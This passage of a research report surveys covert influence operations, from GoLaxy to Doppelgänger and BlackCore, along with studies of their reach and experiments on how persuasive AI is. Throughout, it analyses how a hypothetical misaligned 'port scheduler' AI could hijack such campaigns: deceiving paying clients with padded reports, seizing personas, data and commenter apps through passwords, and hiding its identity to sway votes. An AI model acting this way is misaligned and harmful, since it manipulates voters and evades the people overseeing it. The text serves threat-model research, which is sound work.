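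Most of the dated files come from 2020, 2022 and 2023. The presentation on GoPro refers to the 2020 Hong Kong security law as recent, so the writing tools it describes predate ChatGPT. GoLaxy has since added DeepSeek to its public platform and can probably write far better propaganda now than when it made these claims. But better text would not solve its problems with accounts. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) concludes that GoLaxy has struggled to create personas on Facebook, that its known accounts are at an early stage, and that most systems in the Chinese industry still depend on human operators.

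### Hong Kong, Taiwan and the US Congress

The developers' main example was the Hong Kong security law. They said they searched 180,000 Hong Kong Twitter users and found more than 3,000 people who were central to the debate, including over 100 opinion leaders. Goldstein and Benson write that an army of fake profiles then "corrected" these people. In the script, the developers wrote only that the system rapidly rebuts its targets once it finds them. They gave no number of replies and no evidence that anyone in Hong Kong changed their mind. The *Times* also describes an attempt to spread Elon Musk's praise of China's pandemic policy through fake Facebook accounts, but this seems to have made little difference.

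GoLaxy's Taiwan database is its most valuable known collection. It holds detailed files on 170 politicians and entries on 75 parties and nearly 24,000 civic groups, according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026). It also contains about 23 million household registration records from closed sources, roughly as many as Taiwan has people. A user can ask which politicians organise protests against China in a particular district. The Online Citizen reports that the company also planned at least 100 personas who would speak Mandarin, Taiwanese and English in scripted situations, while Taipei Times (2026) reports that GoLaxy had already created them.

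In a report dated 1 December 2023, six weeks before Taiwan's presidential election, GoLaxy's analysts reviewed a week of online debate. Most of the report resembled an ordinary political consultancy's work, but at the end the analysts recommended mobilising a "net army" against the ruling party's claim that its main rival was selling out Taiwan to China. They also advised preparing for the ruling party to win, which it did. The *Times* could not establish whether GoLaxy had generated or distributed any propaganda during the campaign, and former officials disagree about whether the wider Chinese effort worked.

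Doublethink Lab, a research group in Taipei, was confident in linking four social media accounts to GoLaxy. Two of them had company engineers among their followers or friends. GoLaxy claimed several hundred accounts, but researchers would be unlikely to find them all.

According to the *Times*, GoLaxy claimed to have profiles of 117 current and former members of Congress, and all those named in the documents were Republicans. The Online Citizen describes a dashboard that covers every member of the 117th Congress, which sat from 2021 to 2023 and had 535 seats. Since the number 117 appears in both accounts, one outlet seems to have misread the files. Both also mention thousands of other Americans, but the *Times* could not tell how detailed the information was or what GoLaxy did with it.

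A specification from March 2024 makes the American project look less alarming. GoLaxy's designers planned to take election results from ABC News and campaign finance figures from the Federal Election Commission, and to have staff enter by hand whatever the software could not collect. They listed the requirements for two of the main analysis functions as undecided. Former American officials told the *Times* they had seen no evidence of a GoLaxy operation in the United States.

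### The Social Design Agency's reports to the Kremlin

The Social Design Agency, the Russian firm behind Doppelgänger, set targets for public opinion. The US Justice Department attached some of the agency's planning papers to a September 2024 affidavit. In one project, the agency aimed to raise the share of Americans who thought their country was doing too much for Ukraine to 51%. It also kept a list of more than 2,800 influencers in 81 countries, and another of more than 1,900 "anti-influencers" whose views it disliked. The affidavit quotes notes that the agency's head, Ilya Gambashidze, took at meetings with Kremlin officials, and these notes are much stronger evidence of who gave the orders than any match between web addresses.

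Later that month the Estonian outlet Delfi, the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and their partners reported on a large leak from the agency. In internal figures, the agency claimed that its bots had posted 33.9 million comments in the first four months of 2024, about 280,000 a day. The client could not tell from this count how many people had read them.

Thomas Rid, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, argued in *The Lies Russia Tells Itself* (2024) that the agency had exaggerated its impact to its funders. Its staff collected Western news stories, fact-checks and official warnings about Doppelgänger and presented them as proof of success. In Rid's view, this anxious coverage gave the campaign its biggest boost. Exposing the operation could therefore make it look more successful to the Kremlin, even if it persuaded nobody.

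Rid's argument weakens the claim that such campaigns work, but it also suggests how an AI could misuse one. The agency's clients apparently accepted reports they could not check. An AI running the campaign could send them the same kind of report, full of comment counts and press clippings, while using some of the accounts to promote its own message. The clients would notice if the AI dropped their message altogether, but among millions of comments they might miss a few hundred posts on another subject, such as port inspections.

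American prosecutors also described a much more expensive way to reach an audience. On the day they released the affidavit, they charged two employees of the Russian state broadcaster RT with secretly sending nearly $10 million to a Tennessee company that published videos by well-known conservative commentators. According to the indictment, the money was attributed to a fictitious rich investor called Eduard Grigoriann. One commentator's contract was worth $400,000 a month. Prosecutors did not accuse the commentators of knowing the money's source. If the allegations are true, a single persona with a large budget gained access to audiences that thousands of bots could not reach.

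### Software for running personas

Some contractors and state agencies use special software to manage their personas. In July 2024, American, Canadian and Dutch agencies described Meliorator, a program that people linked to RT had used on behalf of Russia's security service, the FSB. Operators could choose the nationality, biography and political views of each persona, which they called a "soul". They could then have it post, repost other accounts or like posts through automated actions they called "thoughts". When the agencies examined the program, it worked only on X.

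The US Justice Department identified 968 accounts that Russian operators ran with a program called Meliorator. It also seized two web domains that supplied the accounts' email addresses, and X suspended the accounts. The operators still had the program, and the lost accounts would have been easy to replace.

In 2023, a group of newsrooms led by the French organisation Forbidden Stories published recordings of meetings between three undercover journalists and the leader of Team Jorge, a group of Israeli contractors. He used the name Jorge and tried to disguise where he was, but reporters identified him as Tal Hanan, who presented himself as a counter-terrorism expert, according to OCCRP's *Hacks, Bots and Blackmail*. Hanan showed the journalists a program called AIMS, which he said controlled more than 30,000 fake profiles. Some of these had accounts on several platforms, and a few had credit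 cards. He offered to interfere in an election for between €6 million and €15 million.

Hanan also claimed to have worked on 33 presidential campaigns and succeeded in 27. As with GoLaxy, the buyer cannot check such a claim, because a candidate who hired him might have won anyway. To test whether he controlled the accounts, the journalists asked him to spread a false rumour that Emmanuel, an emu famous on social media, had died, and his bots promoted it. Hanan denied any wrongdoing but did not answer OCCRP's detailed questions.

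### BlackCore's lessons in Angola

Some governments want to learn to run influence operations themselves. BlackCore, another Israeli contractor, trained Angolan government employees and supervised them as they launched an operation, according to *BlackCore’s Influence Operations for Hire* (2026) by The Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. The course lasted about three months in 2026. Students learned to praise the government's work, develop fake profiles and spread posts more widely, according to Zazoom's Italian news summary, *Ecco come un’azienda israeliana di marketing insegna ai governi a disinformare* (2026).

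BlackCore also sold complete campaigns. *Фейки, боты и «правильные» комментарии. BlackCore превратила информационные операции в B2B-сервис* (Antipov, 2026) describes a package of personas, content, artificial promotion and analytics. According to УНН's *Франция обвинила израильскую компанию BlackCore во вмешательстве в выборы в нескольких государствах* (2026), in June 2026 Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, accused the company of interfering in elections in France, the United States and Scotland, and the French government asked Israel for an official explanation. A government that cancelled the service would lose all of it, but officials who had completed the course would still know how to run an operation.

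A capable AI would gain almost nothing from the lessons, since it could already write profiles and posts. The officials would be far more useful to it because they can approve payments, speak to local editors and ask the police to leave an operation alone.

### American programmes

The United States has also run covert influence operations. In June 2024 Reuters revealed that the Pentagon had used fake accounts from 2020 into 2021 to undermine trust in China's Covid vaccine, chiefly in the Philippines. Reuters found at least 300 accounts on X that matched what former military officials had described. Some called the Chinese vaccine fake, although the World Health Organization considered it safe and effective. In Muslim countries, the campaign spread the idea that the vaccine contained pork gelatine.

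Reuters reported that one of the contractors, General Dynamics IT, won a $493 million contract in 2024 to continue providing clandestine influence services. Reuters didn't establish how many people had refused a vaccine because of the campaign. In a letter to the Philippine government dated 25 June 2024, the Pentagon admitted to "missteps" in its messages about Covid.

American special forces have since looked for ways to automate such work. In 2024 the news site The Intercept reported that they wanted technology to create online personas that looked like real people, with photographs and video. A year later The Intercept obtained a US Special Operations Command wish list for the next five to seven years. It includes teams of AI agents that would read online debate, answer posts, "suppress dissenting arguments" and write source material for other messages to cite. The command also wants models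 of entire societies to test campaigns on, and access to the profiles and systems of people who try to discredit its messages.

The document lists things the command wants to buy, so it doesn't prove that any of them exist. A spokesman for the command told The Intercept that its rules require human oversight and that these operations do not target the American public. But the command justifies the request by arguing that online debate moves too fast for military staff. If staff cannot keep up with the debate, they will also struggle to review every reply the agents write.

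Experts who spoke to The Intercept disagreed about whether the plan was wise. William Marcellino of the RAND Corporation argued that AI campaigns by China and Russia probably require a response on a similar scale. GoLaxy likewise cited a series of American military research projects to justify its own. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute warned that outsiders can easily divert AI agents from their task, so the campaigns might publish material the command never intended. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a former Pentagon adviser, thought AI "tends to make these campaigns stupider". He pointed to a network run by US Central Command that attracted few followers before researchers exposed it in 2022.

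### What the passwords would open

If the port scheduler obtained all of a large contractor's passwords, it could use some of the contractor's assets immediately, but it could use others only if people kept cooperating.

| Asset | What the passwords would allow | What would limit its value |
|---|---|---|
| Personas | Posting under names that already have a history | Platforms remove accounts, the owner may notice, and most personas have few real followers. |
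| Audience data | Searching the records and copying them | Records go out of date, and detailed profiles may not make messages more persuasive. |
| Software for running personas | Directing hundreds of accounts from one place | It needs working accounts, and a capable AI could write its own. |
| Apps that direct human commenters | Sending instructions to real people | Supervisors check the work, and commenters may question an odd request. |
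| Staff and local contacts | Writing to them in a manager's name | They may want to meet, telephone or see proof. |
| Official protection | Nothing directly | Officials can withdraw it when they discover what the AI is doing. |

Audience data is the most useful asset an AI could take with passwords alone. An AI can buy a new X account for a few cents, but it cannot easily assemble an entire country's household records. It could also copy the data without the owner losing anything, whereas unexpected posts would reveal that a persona had been stolen. GoLaxy's developers made this kind of access simple for software by building 36 interfaces through which other programs could retrieve all the Twitter and Weibo data described in their progress report.

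Other companies hold more sensitive records. Geedge Networks, a Chinese maker of censorship and surveillance equipment, planned to combine each person's internet traffic, movements and social ties into a single profile, as Benson and Goldstein found in a leak from the company. They caution that the system's capabilities are unclear. By 2024 Geedge's researchers were complaining that they had too few AI chips and had turned to simpler methods. An AI that obtained such profiles could use them to find out which adviser a minister trusts, even if the profiles did not help it write a more persuasive post.

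Chinese government offices use apps to assign tasks to human commenters, send them talking points and track whether each has finished, according to Ohlberg. The Communist Youth League has a network of 20 million part-time volunteers for this kind of work, though no single app is known to control them all. An AI with an administrator's password could use such an app to direct people as well as to get data. It could send out its own talking points, and the volunteers would post them from real accounts. The message would have to sound like ordinary party work, because a sudden instruction to oppose port inspections in another country would probably prompt questions.

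Official protection is the hardest asset for a misaligned AI to take over. In August 2025 Angolan police arrested two Russians, a political consultant and a translator, whom prosecutors accused of spreading disinformation and stirring up protests. Desert Radio's *Inside the alleged Russian operation to trigger anti-government protests in Angola* (2026) reports that their lawyers said the indictment lacked "concrete and objective facts". Diarra's *Russia-Africa Information Warfare Exposed in Angola Spy Trial* (2026) reports that a court sentenced both men to prison for terrorism and espionage in July 2026. The officials whom BlackCore trained that year have less to fear from Angolan police because they work for the same government.

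## How much past operations changed what people think

The harbour contractor can tell its client how many people saw Marta's post, but not whether any of them changed their minds. To find that out, researchers need to know what particular people saw, and what they thought before and after seeing it. Few have collected both.

### Russian posts in American Twitter feeds

The most thorough study of this kind, *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023), examines the agency's activity before the 2016 US election. The researchers matched survey responses from 1,496 American Twitter users to the posts in their feeds. The polling firm YouGov interviewed the users in April 2016 and again in late October, then asked after the election how they had voted. The researchers collected eight months of posts from every account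 the respondents followed, 1.2 billion in total, and used Twitter's own list of state-run accounts to identify which posts came from them.

Eady and colleagues estimate that the agency's posts appeared in the feeds of 32 million Americans, but exposure was highly concentrated. Among their respondents, 1%, about fifteen people, accounted for 70% of all exposures to Russian posts, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the median respondent's feed contained no Russian posts. The average feed contained four a day, compared with 35 posts from American politicians and 106 from national news media.

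Those fifteen or so people were also unpromising targets. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did, and most of them probably favoured Donald Trump already. Few people followed a Russian account, and by election day at least three-quarters of exposures came from ordinary users retweeting the agency's posts.

The researchers then checked whether people with more Russian posts in their feeds had changed more between interviews. They found no meaningful link with changes in people's views on eight issues, including the border wall and tariffs on China, or in their political ideology, how far apart they thought the two candidates were, or their vote. They estimated that exposure had lowered Trump's vote by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78.

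Trump won Wisconsin, one of the states Hillary Clinton needed, by 0.77 points. The top of the study's range is a gain for Trump of 0.78 points among Twitter users, but only about 21% of American adults used Twitter. Across all adults, the gain would be about 0.16 points, which would change the margin by about 0.33 points because a voter who switches sides changes it by two votes. So even the top of the range would probably not have decided Wisconsin through Twitter alone. The estimate doesn't cover Facebook, where 126 million users could have seen Russian content, or the leaks of hacked documents.

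Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency’s impact on the political attitudes*, studied a later period and closer contact. They surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter often, in October 2017 and again in November. About 19% had at some point interacted with the agency's accounts, for example by liking or following one, or by having a friend who mentioned one. The researchers used six measures: two of dislike of the other party, two of strength of ideology, the number of political accounts each person followed, and the share of those accounts on the person's own side. None changed detectably. The people most likely to have interacted with the Russian accounts followed politics closely and mostly followed accounts from their own party, so they had little room to become more partisan.

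### Effects these studies could have missed

Failing to detect an effect is strong evidence against it only if the study could have detected one of a realistic size. Bail and colleagues mainly compared 44 people who first interacted with the Russian accounts between the two surveys with 1,106 who had not interacted with them. A simple comparison of groups that size would usually miss an effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations, or eight points on a 100-point scale where about two-thirds of people score within 20 points of the average. The researchers also detected no effect when they counted more people as exposed.

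The larger study was more sensitive. For 17 of its 18 measures of issue positions, ideology and perceived polarisation, Eady and colleagues could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations. But they cite a large field experiment in which televised issue advertisements moved opinion by about 0.01 standard deviations. Both studies could have missed the effect of a Russian campaign ten times as persuasive as those advertisements.

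Neither study was an experiment. The agency chose its audiences and users chose whom to follow, so heavily exposed people differed from everyone else in ways that the researchers could only partly correct for. Randomly assigning people to receive propaganda would solve this, but Bail and colleagues consider it highly unethical. Another working paper found that Twitter users changed how often they tweeted, and in what tone, after the agency's bots contacted them. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* reports that the working paper described this finding as correlational too.

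Averages can also hide an effect on a small group. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* cites a large field experiment in which social media campaigns had no average effect but mobilised particular subgroups. Suppose the harbour goes to a referendum and the contractor tries to discourage the harbour's supporters in a few towns from voting. If these supporters make up 2% of the electorate and a tenth of them stay at home, national turnout falls by 0.2 points. A survey of 1,500 voters would include about thirty of them, and only three would have stayed at home because of the campaign, too few to distinguish from chance.

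Researchers can also miss people who were exposed indirectly. If a fisherman reads Marta's post and repeats her argument to friends in a bar, researchers would count those friends as unexposed because they never saw her account. Warren, Linvill and Saucier (2026) argue in *State-sponsored agenda setting* that comparing exposed and unexposed people could therefore substantially understate an operation's effect.

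### Lawful campaigns as a yardstick

Ordinary political campaigns are a useful comparison because they have large budgets and researchers can test them with experiments. Eady and colleagues cite estimates that Facebook advertisements or campaign videos change vote choice by about 0.7 percentage points, an effect too small to distinguish from zero in the research they rely on. One of their sources, by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, pooled 59 randomised experiments and found small effects whatever the message, sender or audience. Bail and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found an average campaign effect of zero. One explanation, from the campaign researchers Joshua Kalla and David Broockman as summarised in *On or off topic?*, is that voters have heard so many arguments by election day that one more hardly matters.

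These numbers make the port scheduler's task look harder. In the earlier example of a referendum on port inspections, a campaign reached a third of voters and defeated the bill by turning 2% of the voters it reached against it. If the campaign had turned only 0.7% of them, support would have fallen from 50.4% to about 50.2% and the bill would have passed.

Eady and colleagues suggest that the effect of advertising might be an upper limit on what the Russian campaign could have achieved. That is plausible for posts that people scroll past, since participants in advertising experiments at least see the advertisement. It is less convincing for a trusted persona, because voters know who paid for an advertisement and can discount it, but Marta's neighbours don't know that anyone is paying her. None of these studies tested the effect of months of friendly conversation with such a persona.

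### DC Weekly before and after AI

Both Twitter studies cover operations from before propagandists had language models. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, examined a Russian-linked operation as it adopted one. The website DC Weekly posed as an American news outlet, with invented journalists. Until September 2023 it copied articles almost word for word, mostly from the right-wing site The Gateway Pundit and from RT. On 20 September it began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles, mainly from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the change because the model's notes sometimes remained in the published text. One note described the article as favouring Republicans and portraying Democrats negatively, as instructed. Others contained importance scores for source articles, presumably to help the operators choose what to publish.

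Wack and colleagues collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the site began using AI, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period beforehand. The operators may have made other changes at the same time, such as hiring staff, but the timing makes AI the most likely cause of the increase.

The site also covered a different mix of subjects, with more on guns, crime and international news. The researchers report that topic diversity almost doubled, but their figures show a rise of about half, from 0.29 to 0.45. Their measure also captures how many topics each article mixes together, so a newspaper that devoted each article to a single subject would score near zero however many subjects it covered. The site's wider choice of source material is better evidence that its range grew. AI could translate Russian articles and give mainstream American ones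 the desired slant.

The researchers recruited 880 American adults and showed them articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten after. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with an article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Readers found the website equally credible in both cases.

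AI therefore gave DC Weekly more articles without making each one more convincing. The older articles were hard to beat because professional partisan writers had produced most of them. GPT-3 was also far weaker than current models, so the result is weak evidence of what an operator could write today. More importantly, the researchers paid participants to read the articles, whereas real readers first had to find DC Weekly.

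### Changing the subject

DC Weekly's routine articles served mainly to make it look like a newspaper when it published stories its operators had invented. One claimed that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media.

Storm-1516, the Russian operation known for staged videos, produced the yacht story. Warren and colleagues, from the Clemson University group that helped expose the operation, measured what such stories did to public conversation rather than belief. They studied eleven false stories from July 2023 to December 2024 about extravagant purchases by Zelensky or his wife. The stories contained words that almost nobody had used about the couple before, such as "Bugatti" and "Cartier", so the researchers counted posts on X that mentioned both Zelensky and one of these words. This let them include people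 who had never seen the original post. They also had an AI model classify a sample of 40,000 posts about Zelensky by whether they implied corruption, and they checked Google searches.

| Period | Posts about Zelensky that contained the story's keywords | Posts about Zelensky that implied corruption | Google searches about Zelensky that contained the keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks before release | Under 0.1% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
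| First week | Up 7.6 points | Up 6.8 points | Up 5.3 points |
| Second week | Up about 1 point | No clear change | Up 2.5 points |
| Third week | No clear change | No clear change | Up 0.8 points |

X users posted about Zelensky roughly 75,000 times a day, so 7.6% of an average week's posts is about 40,000. The effect faded quickly, but the operators kept releasing new stories. The researchers estimate that corruption took up about 10% more of the conversation over the 78 weeks than it otherwise would have. Fact-checkers answered nearly every story, often within days, yet posts that rebutted corruption claims made up only 0.3% of the total.

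Bots could have inflated these figures, but the results held when the researchers removed accounts with few followers, and bots on X would not explain the rise in Google searches. Some of those searches may have come from people checking a story they doubted. The eleven stories also may not be typical, because Storm-1516 released at least 65 in this period. Warren and colleagues suggest that the operation may have had a sustained influence over 7 to 10% of the discussion of its chosen topics, but this assumes that the other stories, which the study didn't measure, did equally well.

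A change in what people discuss could affect policy without changing anyone's opinion. Politicians often treat online discussion as a sign of what their supporters care about, and Warren and colleagues cite research showing that American legislators are more likely to follow the public's choice of topics than to lead it. In Jackson and Hendrix's interview *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (2026), Linvill said that the Russians "aren't trying to target necessarily beliefs" and that any marketing company would celebrate a share of about 8%.

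Some politicians repeated the stories. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican member of Congress, linked to the yacht story while arguing against aid to Ukraine. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) reports that JD Vance, now the vice president, also repeated one of the operation's stories. These examples are good evidence of the stories' reach but weak evidence that they influenced policy, because Greene already opposed the aid and Congress approved a large package for Ukraine in April 2024, a few months after the yacht story spread.

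For the port scheduler, an effect that lasts a week might be enough. If a false story about a bribed inspector filled the news just before the vote, members of parliament might postpone the bill, even if the public forgot the story within a month. An AI that needed lasting public support would gain much less from such a brief effect.

### Silence, distrust and chatbots

Opinion surveys also miss the effects of operations that silence people. If harassment drives a port inspector off social media, her readers may never learn what she would have written, and a survey would find their views unchanged. Chinese operators attempted something similar when they tried to get the dissident Hui Bo's account restricted. Measuring their success would require a record of critics' posts and audiences over time.

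Distrust is easier to measure in surveys, but its causes are harder to trace. Eady and colleagues suggest that Russia's campaign may have had its greatest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked. Years of speculation about interference fed doubts about the legitimacy of Trump's victory, and may have made some people more willing to believe claims of fraud in 2020. Most of that speculation came from American politicians and journalists, and it was also about the hacking, so the Twitter posts can explain only part of it. Bail told PsyPost, in *Study finds no evidence Russian troll campaign impacted polarization*, that his team had not examined effects on public trust or the news cycle.

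AI tools have added another indirect route for false claims to reach voters. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a Russia-linked fake video accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its false claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The think tank argues that chatbots can make such claims more credible than any social media post could. Counts of the video's viewers would miss voters who heard the accusation only from an AI tool.

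### Romania's annulled election

On 6 December 2024, two days before the run-off, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the presidential election over a suspected influence operation. Călin Georgescu, a nationalist whom most polls had put in single figures, had won the first round on 24 November with about 23% of the vote. Intelligence files that the president had declassified described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in support of Georgescu shortly before the vote. They also described payments to people who promoted him, although he had declared no campaign spending.

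The files were evidence of coordinated promotion and suggested that a state was involved, but they did not publicly prove that Russia had directed it or establish how many votes it had won. The Romanian news site Snoop later reported that the National Liberal Party, which was in government, had paid for a TikTok campaign that ended up helping Georgescu. So at least some of the promotion may have come from a domestic rival's mistake.

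The authorities barred Georgescu from standing in the May 2025 rerun, but another nationalist, George Simion, won about 41% in the first round before losing the run-off. Many Romanians evidently wanted a candidate of this kind, though TikTok may still have helped them settle on Georgescu, who had been little known. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to match voters' TikTok feeds to their choices, as Eady and colleagues did with Twitter.

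The court's response had a much clearer effect than the videos, because it cancelled more than nine million votes. Most operators lose when investigators discover their fake accounts, but a misaligned AI that only needs a delay might gain. The port scheduler could benefit if the discovery led parliament to postpone a referendum on inspections, even if the accounts had not persuaded any voters.

### Reach fails most often

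Of the three things an operation must do, producing content is rarely where it fails. The Social Design Agency claimed to produce millions of comments a month, and DC Weekly more than doubled its output within weeks. Language used to be a weakness. Renée DiResta, a propaganda researcher at Georgetown, says in its McCourt School's *Full Spectrum Propaganda Explained* that older fake accounts often misused slang or copied their text, but that AI can now write convincingly for a particular community.

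Past operations have most often failed because they reached few people. Doppelgänger's bots and the Chinese "cyber special operations" both drew little genuine engagement. DFRLab's *Iranian election interference* (2024) notes that a group of Iranian accounts removed in January 2019 had about two million followers, while later Iranian networks had far fewer. The decline coincided with sanctions, seizures of web addresses and stricter enforcement by platforms, though Iranian operators were also moving towards smaller, more specific audiences. Even in the 2016 campaign, 1% of the Russian agency's accounts produced 89% of its posts that appeared in respondents' feeds, so nearly all the other accounts added little to its reach.

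Pro-Iranian groups drew millions of views in 2026 with AI-made videos mocking Trump, some in the style of the Lego films, but their influence is unclear, according to PBS's *Pro-Iran groups deploy AI to troll Trump, influence the war narrative*.

Influence operations also have a poor record of persuading people, but researchers have tested persuasion far less often, partly because most operations never gather an audience large enough to study. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can improve the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but leaves open whether they influence public opinion. The evidence so far suggests that brief contact with these operations on social media does not change many people's votes or political views, but there is moderate evidence that a well-connected operation can change what people talk about for a week or so.

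Taking over a typical operation would therefore give a misaligned AI plenty of text, which it could already write itself, but little of the audience it would need. Storm-1516 would be more useful because its paid influencers already have followers. The AI would still have to keep inventing new stories, since people stopped discussing most of its past stories within two weeks.

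## Experiments on how well AI persuades

Researchers who study real operations can rarely tell what the audience would have thought without the operation. Experiments solve this problem by randomly assigning who encounters the persuader. But they also give the persuader an audience, which most real operations lack.

Early experiments tested written propaganda. For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Josh Goldstein (not the Goldstein who published the GoLaxy files) and colleagues took six articles from covert campaigns that probably came from Russia or Iran. They had GPT-3 write new articles making the same claims, then surveyed 8,221 Americans. About 24% of people who read no article about a claim agreed with it, compared with 47% of those who read the original and 44% of those who read GPT-3's version. GPT-3's articles were as persuasive as the originals when a person improved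 the instructions and discarded the weakest articles. The later comparison of DC Weekly's articles before and after it adopted AI gave a similar result.

Marta's readers can reply to her, though, and an article cannot answer them. Since 2024 most of the important experiments have tested conversations.

### Facts persuade, including false ones

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had almost 77,000 British adults chat with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Averaged across its versions, the chatbot moved people by 9.4 points. A 200-word message from the same models moved people by about seven points, and conversation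 was 41 to 52% more effective. Bot networks mostly post messages, so they use the less persuasive format.

The researchers gave the models eight strategies. Offering facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model chose its own approach. Telling a model to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to imitate the patient listening of skilled canvassers, worked less well than letting it choose its own approach. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

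The chatbots could persuade people even with inaccurate claims. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimate that a chatbot combining the most persuasive features would move people by 15.9 points, and opponents of its position by 26.5, but that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The inaccuracy was probably a side effect of making many claims, not the source of the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

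Larger models were more persuasive, but training mattered more. Ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also trained a second model to choose among the draft replies of a small open-weight model, of a kind that can run on a laptop. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about six points to nine, matching one version of GPT-4o.

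People are harder to persuade about candidates in a national election, because they have usually heard a great deal about them. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned more than 2,000 Americans to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. AEI, a Washington think tank, says this is roughly four times the effect of an average advertisement in the 2016 and 2020 elections. The pro-Trump chatbot had a smaller effect on Harris supporters. Lin and colleagues found larger effects, around ten points, among opposition voters before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

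Nature Asia (2025) notes that these voters knew the AI would try to persuade them. This weakens the case for a covert operation, since a persuader may not need to hide that it is trying to persuade. It would still have reasons to hide its identity. For example, fewer people might agree to discuss a law restricting ship-scheduling AI if they knew they would be talking to an AI that schedules ships.

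Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and participants reported more trust in AI after talking to one that promoted the theory. Telling the model to use only accurate information removed most of its ability to mislead, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote conspiracies. A misaligned AI might ignore such an instruction and would have no reason to refuse its own plan. However, later corrections reversed the effect, which would still limit such an AI. Participants who had heard the case for a conspiracy also wrote much the same practice social media posts as before, so people who come to believe a false story may not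 help to spread it.

### Current models against professional persuaders

The models in most of these studies date from 2024 or early 2025. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with professional persuaders and competitive debaters. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. A control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics.

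| Persuader | Average shift, in points out of 100 | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of an online panel | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

None of the human persuaders had an estimated effect reliably above the AI's average. Participants could also give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to the AI, Claude, gave about 15 pence more on average than those who talked to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. People may be more careful with larger sums.

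The AI's advantage came mostly from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it matched the coached debaters.

Given this result, an AI that works through invented people has to give up most of the advantage it has as an open chatbot. Marta, for example, would give herself away if she answered a neighbour within a second with 300 words and a dozen statistics. The AI would still argue as well as a champion debater, and it could do so through a thousand personas at once.

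Chatbots have also been more persuasive than conventional campaign material in other recent experiments. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared several companies' models with short videos in which a person made the case. The chatbots had the larger effect, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. However, the chatbots had an advantage in this comparison because the videos lasted a minute at most and could not respond to objections.

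Much of the effect wears off. In the 2025 British study, 36 to 42% of it remained after a month. The 2026 team contacted people again five to ten months later, usually after about ten. By then the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. A misaligned AI would therefore do best to talk to people shortly before a vote, or to keep talking to them.

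### What personal data adds

Francesco Salvi and colleagues provided the best-known evidence for tailoring arguments to individuals in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They had 900 Americans debate a person or GPT-4 online for about ten minutes. In half the debates, the opponent received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. With these details, GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64% of the comparisons that had a clear winner. Without them, it had no reliable advantage. Human debaters gained nothing from the same information.

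The much larger British study by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found almost no benefit from tailoring. It tested three methods, some of which drew on demographic details and on participants' explanations of their views. Tailoring added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point. Instructing the AI to use facts added about five times as much as the average for tailoring.

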